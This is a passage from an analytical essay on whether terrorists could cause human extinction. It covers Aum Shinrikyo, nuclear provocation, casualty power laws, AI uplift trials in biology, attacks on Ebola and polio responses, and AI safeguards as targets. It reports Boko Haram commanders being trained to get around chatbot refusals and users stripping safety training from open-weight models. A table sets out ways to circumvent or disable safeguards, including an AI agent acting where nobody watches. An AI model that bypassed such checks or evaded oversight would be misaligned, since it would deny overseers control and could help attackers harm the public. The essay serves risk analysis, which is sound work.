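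The cult's chemists did better. They made several nerve agents in the laboratory and killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack. They also built a factory to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin, but it leaked, made workers ill and never came close to that target. The sarin used in the Tokyo subway was impure, hurriedly made and crudely released. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release it, and that the original plan might have killed hundreds or even thousands.

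This record is only partly reassuring. Aum had money, buildings, years of time and a police force reluctant to investigate a religion, and its biologists still achieved nothing. Danzig and colleagues nevertheless compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless clicks don't make the next pull safe. Some of Aum's failures came from specific errors, such as the choice of strain, that a better-informed member might have caught. But correcting those errors would not have brought Aum close to causing extinction. If everything had worked, the result would have been a massacre in Tokyo, because neither anthrax nor sarin spreads from person to person.

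Many people have advanced training in biology and no wish to do harm. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, but the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades. If that is right, he was one of the few people ever to have both the expertise and the will to carry out a biological attack, and his letters killed five people.

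### Provoking a nuclear war

A group that can't build enough weapons might use someone else's. Russia and the United States hold thousands of nuclear warheads, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a technical and a political route to starting a nuclear war. On the technical route, attackers break into the computer systems that control the weapons or warn of an attack, and insiders would help them do this. On the political route, they commit an atrocity and make a rival state look responsible, so that leaders choose war on false information. Faked video or a tense moment between the rivals would help the deception succeed.

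Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. That would very probably be a global collapse, but about three billion people would survive, most of them in countries that had not been bombed.

Terrorists have provoked nuclear-armed states before. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed around a million troops on their border for most of a year. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. Neither country used nuclear weapons in either crisis. Two cases can't establish that the next crisis would end as well, but in both, leaders under extreme provocation looked for a way to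 stop. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this political route unreliable and opportunistic, since it depends on several people in two governments reacting as the attackers need. It may still be the most plausible way for a small group to bring down civilisation with existing technology, because the nuclear arsenals are already in place.

### A superintelligence in terrorist hands

Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI system better than humans at every cognitive task. Such a system could in theory do things for a terrorist that no human team could, including designing weapons or manipulating governments. Nobody has built one, so they put the immediate risk at zero and say it would rise as soon as someone did.

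The size of the increase would depend on what the AI system needed to run. If a laptop and an internet connection were enough, many people could run it. If it needed a large data centre, a terrorist would have to be an employee or recruit one. The second case is more likely for now, because training the strongest current models takes the resources of a very large company, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability.

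To use a superintelligence as a weapon, terrorists would also have to make it do what they wanted, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee. If the terrorists failed, the system might still be dangerous, but in much the same way as it would be in the hands of a careless company. Terrorists add most to the risk when they want to end an owner's control over a dangerous system.

Self-replicating nanorobots, the other speculative weapon in the paper, would have the same advantage as a pathogen because they would copy themselves. But they would need energy and the right raw materials wherever they went, and some scientists doubt that anyone can build them.

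### What past death tolls imply

Another way to approach the question is to measure how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, regardless of how they work. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), fitted curves to the death tolls of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the tolls approximately follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.4. The chance that one of these attacks kills at least x people is therefore roughly proportional to x<sup>−1.4</sup>, so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare.

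The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people. For an attack at least that deadly, the chance that it would be large enough to kill all 8 billion people alive is

(8,000,000,000 / 2,977)<sup>−1.4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−9</sup>,

or one in a billion. An exponent of 2.3 would give one in about 230 million, and 2.5 would give one in about 4.4 billion. Clauset and Woodard also tried curves that fall away faster at the top end, and those would make the figure much smaller. Even if terrorists managed an attack on the scale of 9/11 every ten years, the power law would put the risk of extinction at about one in a hundred million per century.

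This number gives little reason for comfort or worry, because it comes from extending a curve nearly three million times beyond the largest event in the data. Almost all of those events involved guns, bombs and fires. For such weapons, one in a billion is far too high, since no conceivable truck bomb could kill everyone on Earth.

A power law has the wrong shape for deaths from a contagious disease, because it makes every tenfold increase equally hard, however many people have already died. An epidemic is hardest to produce at the start, since most releases would infect nobody or die out after a few cases. Once a disease has killed 10,000 people in several countries, the next tenfold increase may need no further effort from the attackers. The biology of the disease and the response to it limit the final toll, and the record of bombings provides no information about either.

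Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the biological risk separately in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They used several methods because they had limited confidence in each.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 Oxford conference (2% by 2100 from an engineered pandemic) | about 1 in 5,000 |
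| Accidents and misuse in research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Power law for biological and chemical terrorism | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law for biological warfare between states | about 1 in 2 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Survey respondents were asked directly about extinction, but their answers were impressions, and they had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe. The estimate for research is based on official calculations of how often such work might start a pandemic, and on an assumption that one pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction.

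Only the third row is about terrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie drew on earlier work suggesting that the chance of a biological or chemical attack causing at least x casualties falls as x<sup>−0.5</sup>, much more slowly than for terrorism in general. On that basis, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a one in ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. This gives about a one in 7,000 chance of extinction per century, some 14,000 times the figure from the general power law assuming a 9/11 every decade.

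That estimate looks too pessimistic when tested against smaller attacks. If there were one fatal biological attack a year and the chance of at least x deaths fell as x<sup>−0.5</sup>, about a third of attacks would kill at least ten people. The chance of going 25 years without such an attack would be less than one in 10,000, yet no biological attack since 2001 is known to have killed ten. This may be partly because the slower decline describes casualties, including the injured. The Tokyo attack caused thousands of casualties but thirteen deaths. Still, the curve's failure for small attacks does not provide a better estimate for large ones, because a contagious agent would break this extrapolation too. The yearly risk from bioterrorism is probably well under one in a million, but nobody has a sound way of estimating how far under.

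### AI in the hands of an armed group

All these estimates predate today's AI systems, which might change what a small group can do. The best evidence on how terrorists actually use AI comes from north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. She published the study in July 2026. Her later article, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

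Both factions had set up specialist units to put commanders' questions to chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected commanders, in one case 30 to 50 people at once, and taught them how to get around the chatbots' refusals. Former members said they had asked for help with captured weapons, explosives and raids, and with reviewing what had gone wrong. One said they had learned from AI to send 20 fighters where they would once have sent 200 and lost 60. Another said that advice from AI had made their bombs more powerful.

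These accounts come from people who had left the group, and Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved its abilities or claim that AI had enabled otherwise impossible attacks. The foreign trainers belonged to networks that have long passed on other military skills, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the chatbots. Even so, the interviews contradict the common belief that jihadists use AI mainly for propaganda. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI was a "force multiplier" and less likely to lead to new kinds of attack.

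Some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the factions' known use of AI remains conventional. Boko Haram also wants to rule territory, which requires people to govern. A better-organised insurgency may kill many more Nigerians, which is reason enough for governments to act, but it adds very little to the chance of extinction.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a policy brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, argues that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, and groups that cannot risk failure prefer weapons they know will work. When terrorists do innovate, they usually find a new use for something ordinary. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a cheap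 Swiss device made to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. Byman and Subrahmanian also quote the view that claims about AI and terrorism often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use".

The Boko Haram interviews mostly fit this picture. The fighters used AI to do familiar things better, with tools that anyone can buy. A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 also fits. According to the prosecution, the main suspect consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT about making an explosive device.

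The argument is weaker for the few people who might want extinction. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves say that the greater biological danger comes from cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. Such people are not necessarily conservative about weapons, so the past preferences of ordinary groups are a poor guide to what they would choose. They usually lack skilled help, which AI might supply.

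### Testing AI on novices

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from an AI model "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In biology, the results depend heavily on whether the work takes place on a computer or at a laboratory bench.

AI models can greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes tests on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training did longer tasks that involved programming. Novices who had AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this figure with mixed results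 from laboratory work.

The largest public laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked without instructions or help from other people.

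Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but that estimate's range also includes no effect. People with AI got further, on average, before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

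A year before the results came out, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. One explanation for the gap between that score and the results is tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it. If this were the whole explanation, better chatbots would change little.

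Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bench work was a smaller obstacle than the original analysis had suggested. With colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent.

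If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. But it means that bad advice, and not only poor manual skill, held novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but its results may not hold for current ones.

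The newest trial does little to settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a test of whether its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Twenty participants wrote plans for recreating a dangerous virus, and none of them did any laboratory work. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and one unusual result strongly affected the averages. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but a comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help equally. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

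Developers that rely on other kinds of test have become less confident that their models are harmless. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also says it is unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back. Anthropic went further in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

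A known weapon could still kill a great many people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes much the same argument about malicious people with access to AI as Bostrom makes about the apocalyptic residual. But humanity has so far survived the known diseases. For extinction, it matters more whether AI can stand in for the rare experts who might design something worse. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model could not.

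Nobody can safely test that directly, so Anthropic has experts attempt difficult design problems that are harmless in themselves. In one exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2, teams worked on viruses that infect only bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold, but doubted that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of one that had.

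## Attacks on protective measures

People who cannot design a pathogen or provoke a war might still stop others from averting a disaster. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler, and unlike systemic harm, it is deliberate. Scholars of civil wars have long used "spoiler" in a similar sense, for factions that use violence to wreck a peace settlement.

A spoiler, unlike an existential attack, causes a catastrophe only if there is already an outside danger. Steering a harmless asteroid into the Earth would be an existential attack, while blowing up a rocket built to deflect an asteroid would be a spoiler, because it would lead to catastrophe only if an asteroid were already coming.

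The distinction is harder to apply to nuclear war. Bombers who hope to start a war between two nuclear powers are attempting an indirect existential attack, while those who only want to end peace talks between them are spoilers. Either group might carry out the same bombing, and investigators might never learn which outcome the bombers wanted.

The definition also leaves open what attackers must believe about their target. Someone who destroys a protective device believing it is a weapon intends to stop the device, but doesn't intend to leave anyone unprotected. It makes sense to count such attacks as spoilers, because the protection is lost whatever the attacker believed.

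### Four premises

The argument that a spoiler could end humanity by stopping a protective measure depends on four premises. The measure must be critical, meaning that the danger would cause existential harm without it. It must be impossible to repeat or replace in time. Modest means must be enough to stop it, and someone must want to do so.

An asteroid mission seems the clearest case of a critical measure. Kallenborn and Ackerman say an asteroid one to two kilometres across would hit with the force of roughly a million megatons of explosive, enough to destroy agriculture worldwide and directly kill a substantial fraction of humanity. That would be a global collapse, though probably not extinction. They also describe 2022 AP7, an asteroid 1.1 to 2.3 kilometres across, as large enough to destroy humanity, but that goes further than their own account of the damage. Astronomers don't expect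 2022 AP7 to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries.

A protective measure is critical only if it would have worked, and the one in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article's scenario would not have. In the scenario, an asteroid 20 kilometres across is three months away and NASA plans to ram it with a spacecraft, but a truck bomb damages the launch pad and the repairs take three weeks too long. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A 20-kilometre asteroid has about two million times the volume, so the same impact would shift it by roughly a centimetre in three months. It would have to move thousands of kilometres to miss the Earth.

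With decades of warning, a much smaller push can deflect an asteroid, but there is usually also time to build another rocket if the first is lost. An attack is therefore most likely to prevent deflection when the warning is long enough for the mission to work but too short for a second attempt. Orbital timing widens this range, because a spacecraft can reach a given asteroid efficiently only at certain times, and a delay of a few weeks might postpone the launch by a year or more.

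This part of the argument does not hold for a climate summit. Climate change does its harm over decades or centuries, and Kallenborn and Ackerman note that leaders could meet again a few weeks or even years later. Recent history supports this. On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, seventeen days before a United Nations climate conference was due to open there. The conference opened on time and produced the Paris Agreement. The COVID-19 pandemic later delayed the Glasgow conference by a year, but negotiations continued.

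The effect of attacks on peace talks is harder to judge. In February 2007, bombs on a train from Delhi towards Pakistan killed 68 people just before Pakistan's foreign minister arrived in Delhi for talks. The talks went ahead, and within days India and Pakistan signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear weapons accidents. After gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008, India suspended the peace dialogue, which did not formally resume until 2011, but the two countries did not go to war. These talks took place in peacetime, whereas the Irregular Warfare Initiative article describes hypothetical talks between nuclear powers already at war, when losing even a week could matter.

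The premise that attackers need only modest means holds best for peace talks, since a massacre elsewhere in either country may be enough to disrupt them. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that disrupting a major summit would take little more than small arms or explosives, and that attackers could overcome the security around it. They also point out that NASA is mainly a civilian agency and unlikely to emphasise security as much as an army. But if the world knew that a single rocket was its only defence against an approaching asteroid, soldiers would surround the launch site, and a sympathiser on the staff would become a bigger worry than an attack from outside.

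Many groups would want to wreck a peace deal whose terms they hated, but governments can usually restart talks. Climate policy has fewer violent opponents, although Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine radical environmentalists sabotaging it for fear that the world will settle on poor or harmful measures. The asteroid mission is the measure most plausibly both critical and unrepeatable, but it has the fewest likely attackers because hardly any political cause would gain from an impact.

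### Multiplying the chances

The premises translate into a product. The chance that a spoiler causes existential harm in the coming century is

D × U × A × S,

where D is the chance that the danger arises, U the chance that nobody can repeat or replace the measure in time, A the chance that somebody attempts to stop it, and S the chance that the attempt succeeds. Each chance after D assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A is therefore the chance of an attempt when an asteroid is already on its way, which may be much higher than in an ordinary year.

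Suppose D is 1 in 5,000. This matches the usual estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. The other values are guesses for the sake of illustration: 0.1 for U, 0.1 for A and 0.5 for S. Then

1/5,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1/1,000,000,

or one in a million per century. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Risk per century |
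|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million |
| Every attempt succeeds (S = 1) | 1 in 500,000 |
| Somebody is certain to try (A = 1) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nobody can ever repeat the measure (U = 1) | 1 in 100,000 |
| All three of these together | 1 in 5,000 |
| The danger has a chance of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| The danger has a chance of 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

The probability of the danger itself matters most because it limits the total risk. Doubling any of the four terms doubles the product, but U and A can increase at most tenfold from these values, and S can only double. Even with all three at their maximum, the risk is 1 in 5,000, which is the chance of the asteroid. People who attack only protective measures therefore can't add more risk than those measures were preventing.

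The figure of 1 in 5,000 is too high for the coming century. Astronomers have found roughly 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of them will hit the Earth in that time. The chance of an impact from an undiscovered one is about 1 in 100,000, which lowers the product to 1 in 20 million. The formula also assumes that the mission would have worked without interference. If deflection had only an even chance of working, the risk from a spoiler would be half that.

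A more common danger raises the product, but U would probably not stay at 0.1. Governments have built many overlapping defences against epidemics and many ways of calming a crisis between nuclear powers because these dangers keep recurring. A single measure that cannot be repeated is more typical of a rare danger, though safeguards on advanced AI might be an exception.

### The Ebola response in eastern Congo

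Kallenborn and Ackerman illustrate spoilers mostly with hypothetical cases, but people have often attacked efforts to protect against lesser dangers. The best-studied attacks were during the Ebola outbreak of 2018–20 in North Kivu and Ituri, two conflict-ridden provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health workers isolated patients, traced and vaccinated their contacts, and buried the dead safely. In February 2019 attackers destroyed the treatment centres at Katwa and Butembo within four days. In April an attack on Butembo's university hospital killed Richard Mouzoko, who was chairing a meeting of health workers. More violence in early May suspended work in the city for several days, according to *Public health round-up* (2019).

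*The cost of insecurity* (Jombart, Jarvis and colleagues, 2020) measured the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, around Butembo before and after the treatment centres were lost. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1. It was 1.10 before the loss and 1.22 in the ten weeks afterwards, a difference that compounds as the disease spreads. With about fifteen days between one case and the next, new cases would be about 60 per cent more numerous by the end of the ten weeks than if the number had stayed at 1.10.

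Jombart and colleagues simulated the outbreak as if the earlier trend had continued, and estimated that the destruction and the disruption that followed caused about 370 extra cases (uncertainty range 46 to 610) and an expected 250 deaths. They cannot attribute the whole increase to the loss of two buildings, because the attacks were also a symptom of growing distrust that would have hampered the work anyway.

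*The exacerbation of Ebola outbreaks by conflict* (Wells, Pandey and colleagues, 2019) combined a timeline of the violence with a model of transmission in the wider outbreak up to June 2019. It found that unrest and attacks affected how quickly health workers isolated patients and how well vaccination protected the population. The violence also reversed a decline in the epidemic.

Attacks on the Ebola response seem to have mattered more for transmission than the fighting around it. *The Impact of Different Types of Violence on Ebola Virus Transmission* (Kelly, Wannier and colleagues, 2020) counted 656 disruptive events, 62 of them directed at the response. Five of these within three weeks were associated with a reproduction number about 52 per cent higher, compared with 18 per cent for eight events of other kinds. The 62 included 11 protests, some by health workers striking for hazard pay,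 so "violence" is a loose term for them. *Dynamics of conflict during the Ebola outbreak* (Kraemer, Pigott and colleagues, 2020) found no significant short-term link between the general level of conflict and transmission, though areas with more conflict had more Ebola over the outbreak as a whole. A later analysis, *Evaluating the risk of conflict on recent Ebola outbreaks*, did associate conflict with 1.88 times the risk of reported cases. This disagreement is about conflict in general, so it is less relevant to spoilers than the evidence on targeted attacks.

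The attackers had varied motives, and few if any seem to have wanted an epidemic. *Epidemic Response amidst Insecurity* (Diarra, Okeibunor and colleagues, 2023) describes religious leaders in Goma who insisted that Ebola was a rumour invented by politicians to subdue the people. In Itave, where militiamen destroyed a treatment centre, an interviewee complained that nobody had told residents about it before building began. In December 2018 the government excluded several areas of North Kivu, an opposition stronghold, from voting in national elections because of the outbreak. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* reports that this deepened mistrust.

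The response recovered because the people running it could change their approach. From May 2019 they acted faster around each case, vaccinated more widely and sent teams to work more closely with local communities. Just before the change, teams had failed to start vaccinating within 72 hours for 75 per cent of the cases that required it. A month later the figure was 12 per cent. Jombart and colleagues found that the reproduction number around Butembo fell to 0.82, but they could not say which of the changes caused the fall. The World Health Organization declared the outbreak over in June 2020.

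This is good evidence that people with ordinary weapons can weaken a defence enough to cause hundreds of deaths, but much weaker evidence that they can defeat one. Health workers had more than a year to try again, and the disease spread slowly enough for them to catch up. It took many attacks across two provinces to delay control, whereas a spoiler in the asteroid scenario has to succeed with a single attack.

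### Vaccinators and disease scientists

Militants in Pakistan have attacked polio vaccinators for more than a decade. In 2011 the CIA ran a sham vaccination drive in Abbottabad while searching for Osama bin Laden, which strengthened an existing suspicion that vaccinators were spies. In 2012 militant commanders banned polio vaccination in Waziristan, on the Afghan border, and said the ban would last until the United States stopped its drone strikes. That December gunmen killed nine polio workers within days, and United Nations agencies suspended their part in the campaign.

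Pakistan recorded 58 polio cases in 2012 and 306 in 2014. The ban probably contributed more to the rise than the killings did, because it kept vaccinators away from hundreds of thousands of children for two years. An army offensive in 2014 drove families out of North Waziristan to places where vaccinators could reach them. Cases fell to eight in 2017 but rose to 74 in 2024. Polio has no prospect of ending humanity, but the Waziristan ban shows a motive that the asteroid example misses. The commanders blocked vaccination to gain a concession, and others might threaten a critical measure for the same reason without wanting it to fail.

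On 8 August 2025, a gunman fired about 500 rounds at the Atlanta headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Around 200 of them hit six buildings, according to *CDC workers told to return to office on September 15* (Sottile and Gumbrecht, 2025). He killed a police officer, David Rose, and then himself, but injured no CDC employees. According to *Shooter attacked CDC headquarters to protest COVID-19 vaccines, authorities say* (AP, 2025), papers at his home expressed discontent with COVID-19 vaccines, and investigators said he had wanted to make that discontent public. He therefore had an audience in mind, unlike someone hoping to cause extinction.

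Many employees worked from home until the agency recalled them in mid-September. More than seven months after the attack, AP reported, the agency still had not replaced the bullet-marked windows, each of which had to be custom-made. Congress had by then directed $100 million towards repairs and security, according to the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to HHS Sec. on CDC Campus Repairs and Improvements* (2026). *‘We’re still in hell’* (Newhouse, 2026) found that employees were still shaken a year after the attack.

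None of this measures how much the shooting weakened the country's defences against disease. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of politics, because the CDC had lost about a quarter of its staff to layoffs earlier in 2025, and the administration ousted its director within three weeks of the attack. The gunman damaged buildings and frightened people who work on epidemics, but no terrorist has come close to removing as much of the workforce as the layoffs did.

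### Weather radars

In July 2025 a man broke into the weather radar site of KWTV, an Oklahoma City television station, and disabled the radar. He also damaged links that carried emergency alerts to the station. News 9 (2025), the station's own news service, put the damage at more than $1,000. Southwest Ledger's *‘Veterans on Patrol’ member charged with vandalizing OKC TV station weather radar* reported that service soon resumed. The man pleaded guilty and received a ten-year suspended sentence in February 2026.

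Veterans on Patrol, an anti-government militia, claimed responsibility for vandalizing an Oklahoma TV station's weather radar. Its founder has encouraged attacks on radars in the false belief that the military uses them to control the weather. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Man charged with vandalizing weather radar at Oklahoma TV station* (2025), the authorities have not confirmed any link between the militia and the man charged. The militia's beliefs are therefore at best a likely explanation of his motive.

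About two months before the break-in, the agency that runs the National Weather Service warned staff that the militia wanted to destroy the federal radar network, according to Engadget's *NOAA warns staff a militia group thinks its radars are 'weather weapons'* (2025). That would be far harder than disabling one station's radar. The network has nearly 160 radars, and about 90 per cent of severe weather warnings depend on radar data, according to FedScoop's *NWS wants to accelerate a radar infrastructure overhaul. It’s seeking industry help*. Losing one radar could leave a town, but not the whole country, without good warning of a tornado. Officials also expect critical failures in the 2030s because the equipment is old.

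Timing can make a brief failure more serious. In June 2026, as dangerous heat approached much of the United States, pro-Iranian hackers said they had attacked the National Weather Service's website. They also claimed responsibility for an outage of an emergency-alert platform two days earlier. Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) reported the claims, but hackers have an interest in exaggerating, and a website is only one of the ways forecasts reach the public. The timing, if deliberate, is what makes the hackers resemble an existential spoiler.

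### When the protection looks like the danger

The people behind several of these attacks saw the protective measures themselves as a threat. Militants in Pakistan believed vaccinators were spies, the gunman in Atlanta distrusted the vaccines, and some people in North Kivu thought Ebola was a political trick. By contrast, Kallenborn and Ackerman, writing about asteroids, mainly consider attackers who want an asteroid to hit Earth.

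An asteroid mission could easily provoke the same suspicion. Governments would announce a danger that most people could not see for themselves, and might prepare to launch nuclear explosives to deal with it. Some people would decide that the asteroid was a hoax and the rocket was a weapon. The chance of an attempt would then depend partly on the number of people who distrust their government, which is far larger than the number who want humanity to end. If an attempt became certain, the illustrative risk would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 per century.

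Attacks on health workers and radars are a poor guide to whether an attack on an asteroid deflection mission would succeed. Vaccinators work in public, in thousands of places and for years, which gives attackers many chances to reach them and health agencies many chances to recover. A deflection mission might depend on one launch from a guarded site, which would be much harder to attack and to replace.

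## AI safeguards as a target

The safeguards on advanced AI are an obvious target for an existential spoiler, and Ackerman chose them as an example in the interview with Stone. They have to work every day, so a saboteur could choose when to attack them, whereas a rocket meant to stop an asteroid might be vulnerable for a few weeks before launch. Such an attack would have to disable the safeguard and leave the dangerous system running. Most of the evidence about terrorists and AI, however, concerns people who bypass a safeguard for their own purposes and leave it in place for everyone else.

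### Six kinds of safeguard

AI developers and governments rely on six main kinds of safeguard. Attackers can circumvent a safeguard, getting past it for their own use, or disrupt it, removing or disabling it for everyone. The "weights" in the table are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

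| Safeguard | What it does | Circumvention | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A user tricks the model into answering | Somebody shares a copy that no longer refuses |
| Filters and account monitoring | Software checks requests and answers, and staff suspend suspicious users | A user disguises what the requests are for | An insider switches the checks off |
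| Access limits | Only approved customers can use the most capable models | An unapproved person gets an account | Somebody opens the model to the public |
| Security of model weights | Physical and digital barriers stop people copying the model | A thief keeps a copy | A thief publishes a copy |
| Outside testing | Independent experts look for dangers before release | A developer releases a model untested | Threats or violence stop the testers' work |
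| Human oversight | People watch what AI systems do and can stop them | An AI agent acts where nobody is watching | An attack leaves nobody able to intervene |

Losing control of a model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because filters, account monitoring and access limits work only while the developer has the sole copy. Once someone publishes stolen weights, anyone who downloads them can use the model without those protections, and nobody can recall the copies. When a user tricks a chatbot, by contrast, the developer can close the account and retrain the model.

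Most of these protections don't apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. The refusals come with the model, but anyone who downloads it can remove them.

### Getting past the safeguards

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper in October 2026. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author.

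One definition of a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that some laws on the most advanced AI use the same thresholds. These thresholds are very low by the standards of existential risk, since 50 deaths amount to one person in every 160 million worldwide.

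The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. In the interview, Casper expected the harm to be biological, chemical or digital, and to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He reasons that the developer of a closed model controls every point of access and can layer several protections. The developer can leave hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse, check inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about dangerous subjects. Casper thinks a developer who does all this well can make a model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse. Open-weight models allow far fewer reliable protections, and users routinely remove the refusals and share the modified models.

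Casper also estimated that open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones. He expected an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He saw credible risks of a major attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He was less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred.

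Casper's prediction about the type of model is harder to refute than it looks. It excludes only a closed model with good safeguards, and if such a model helped terrorists kill 50 people, most observers would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. His remark that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline. His estimate for open-weight hacking ability is the most useful of his forecasts because anyone can check it.

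Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has tested how AI models respond to requests a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that, of more than 130 models tested, three in five failed. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, which suggests that publishing the weights does not by itself make a model more willing to help. But every model that users had stripped of its safety training failed. A small model from Meta scored 97 out of 100 with its refusals intact and about 3 without them.

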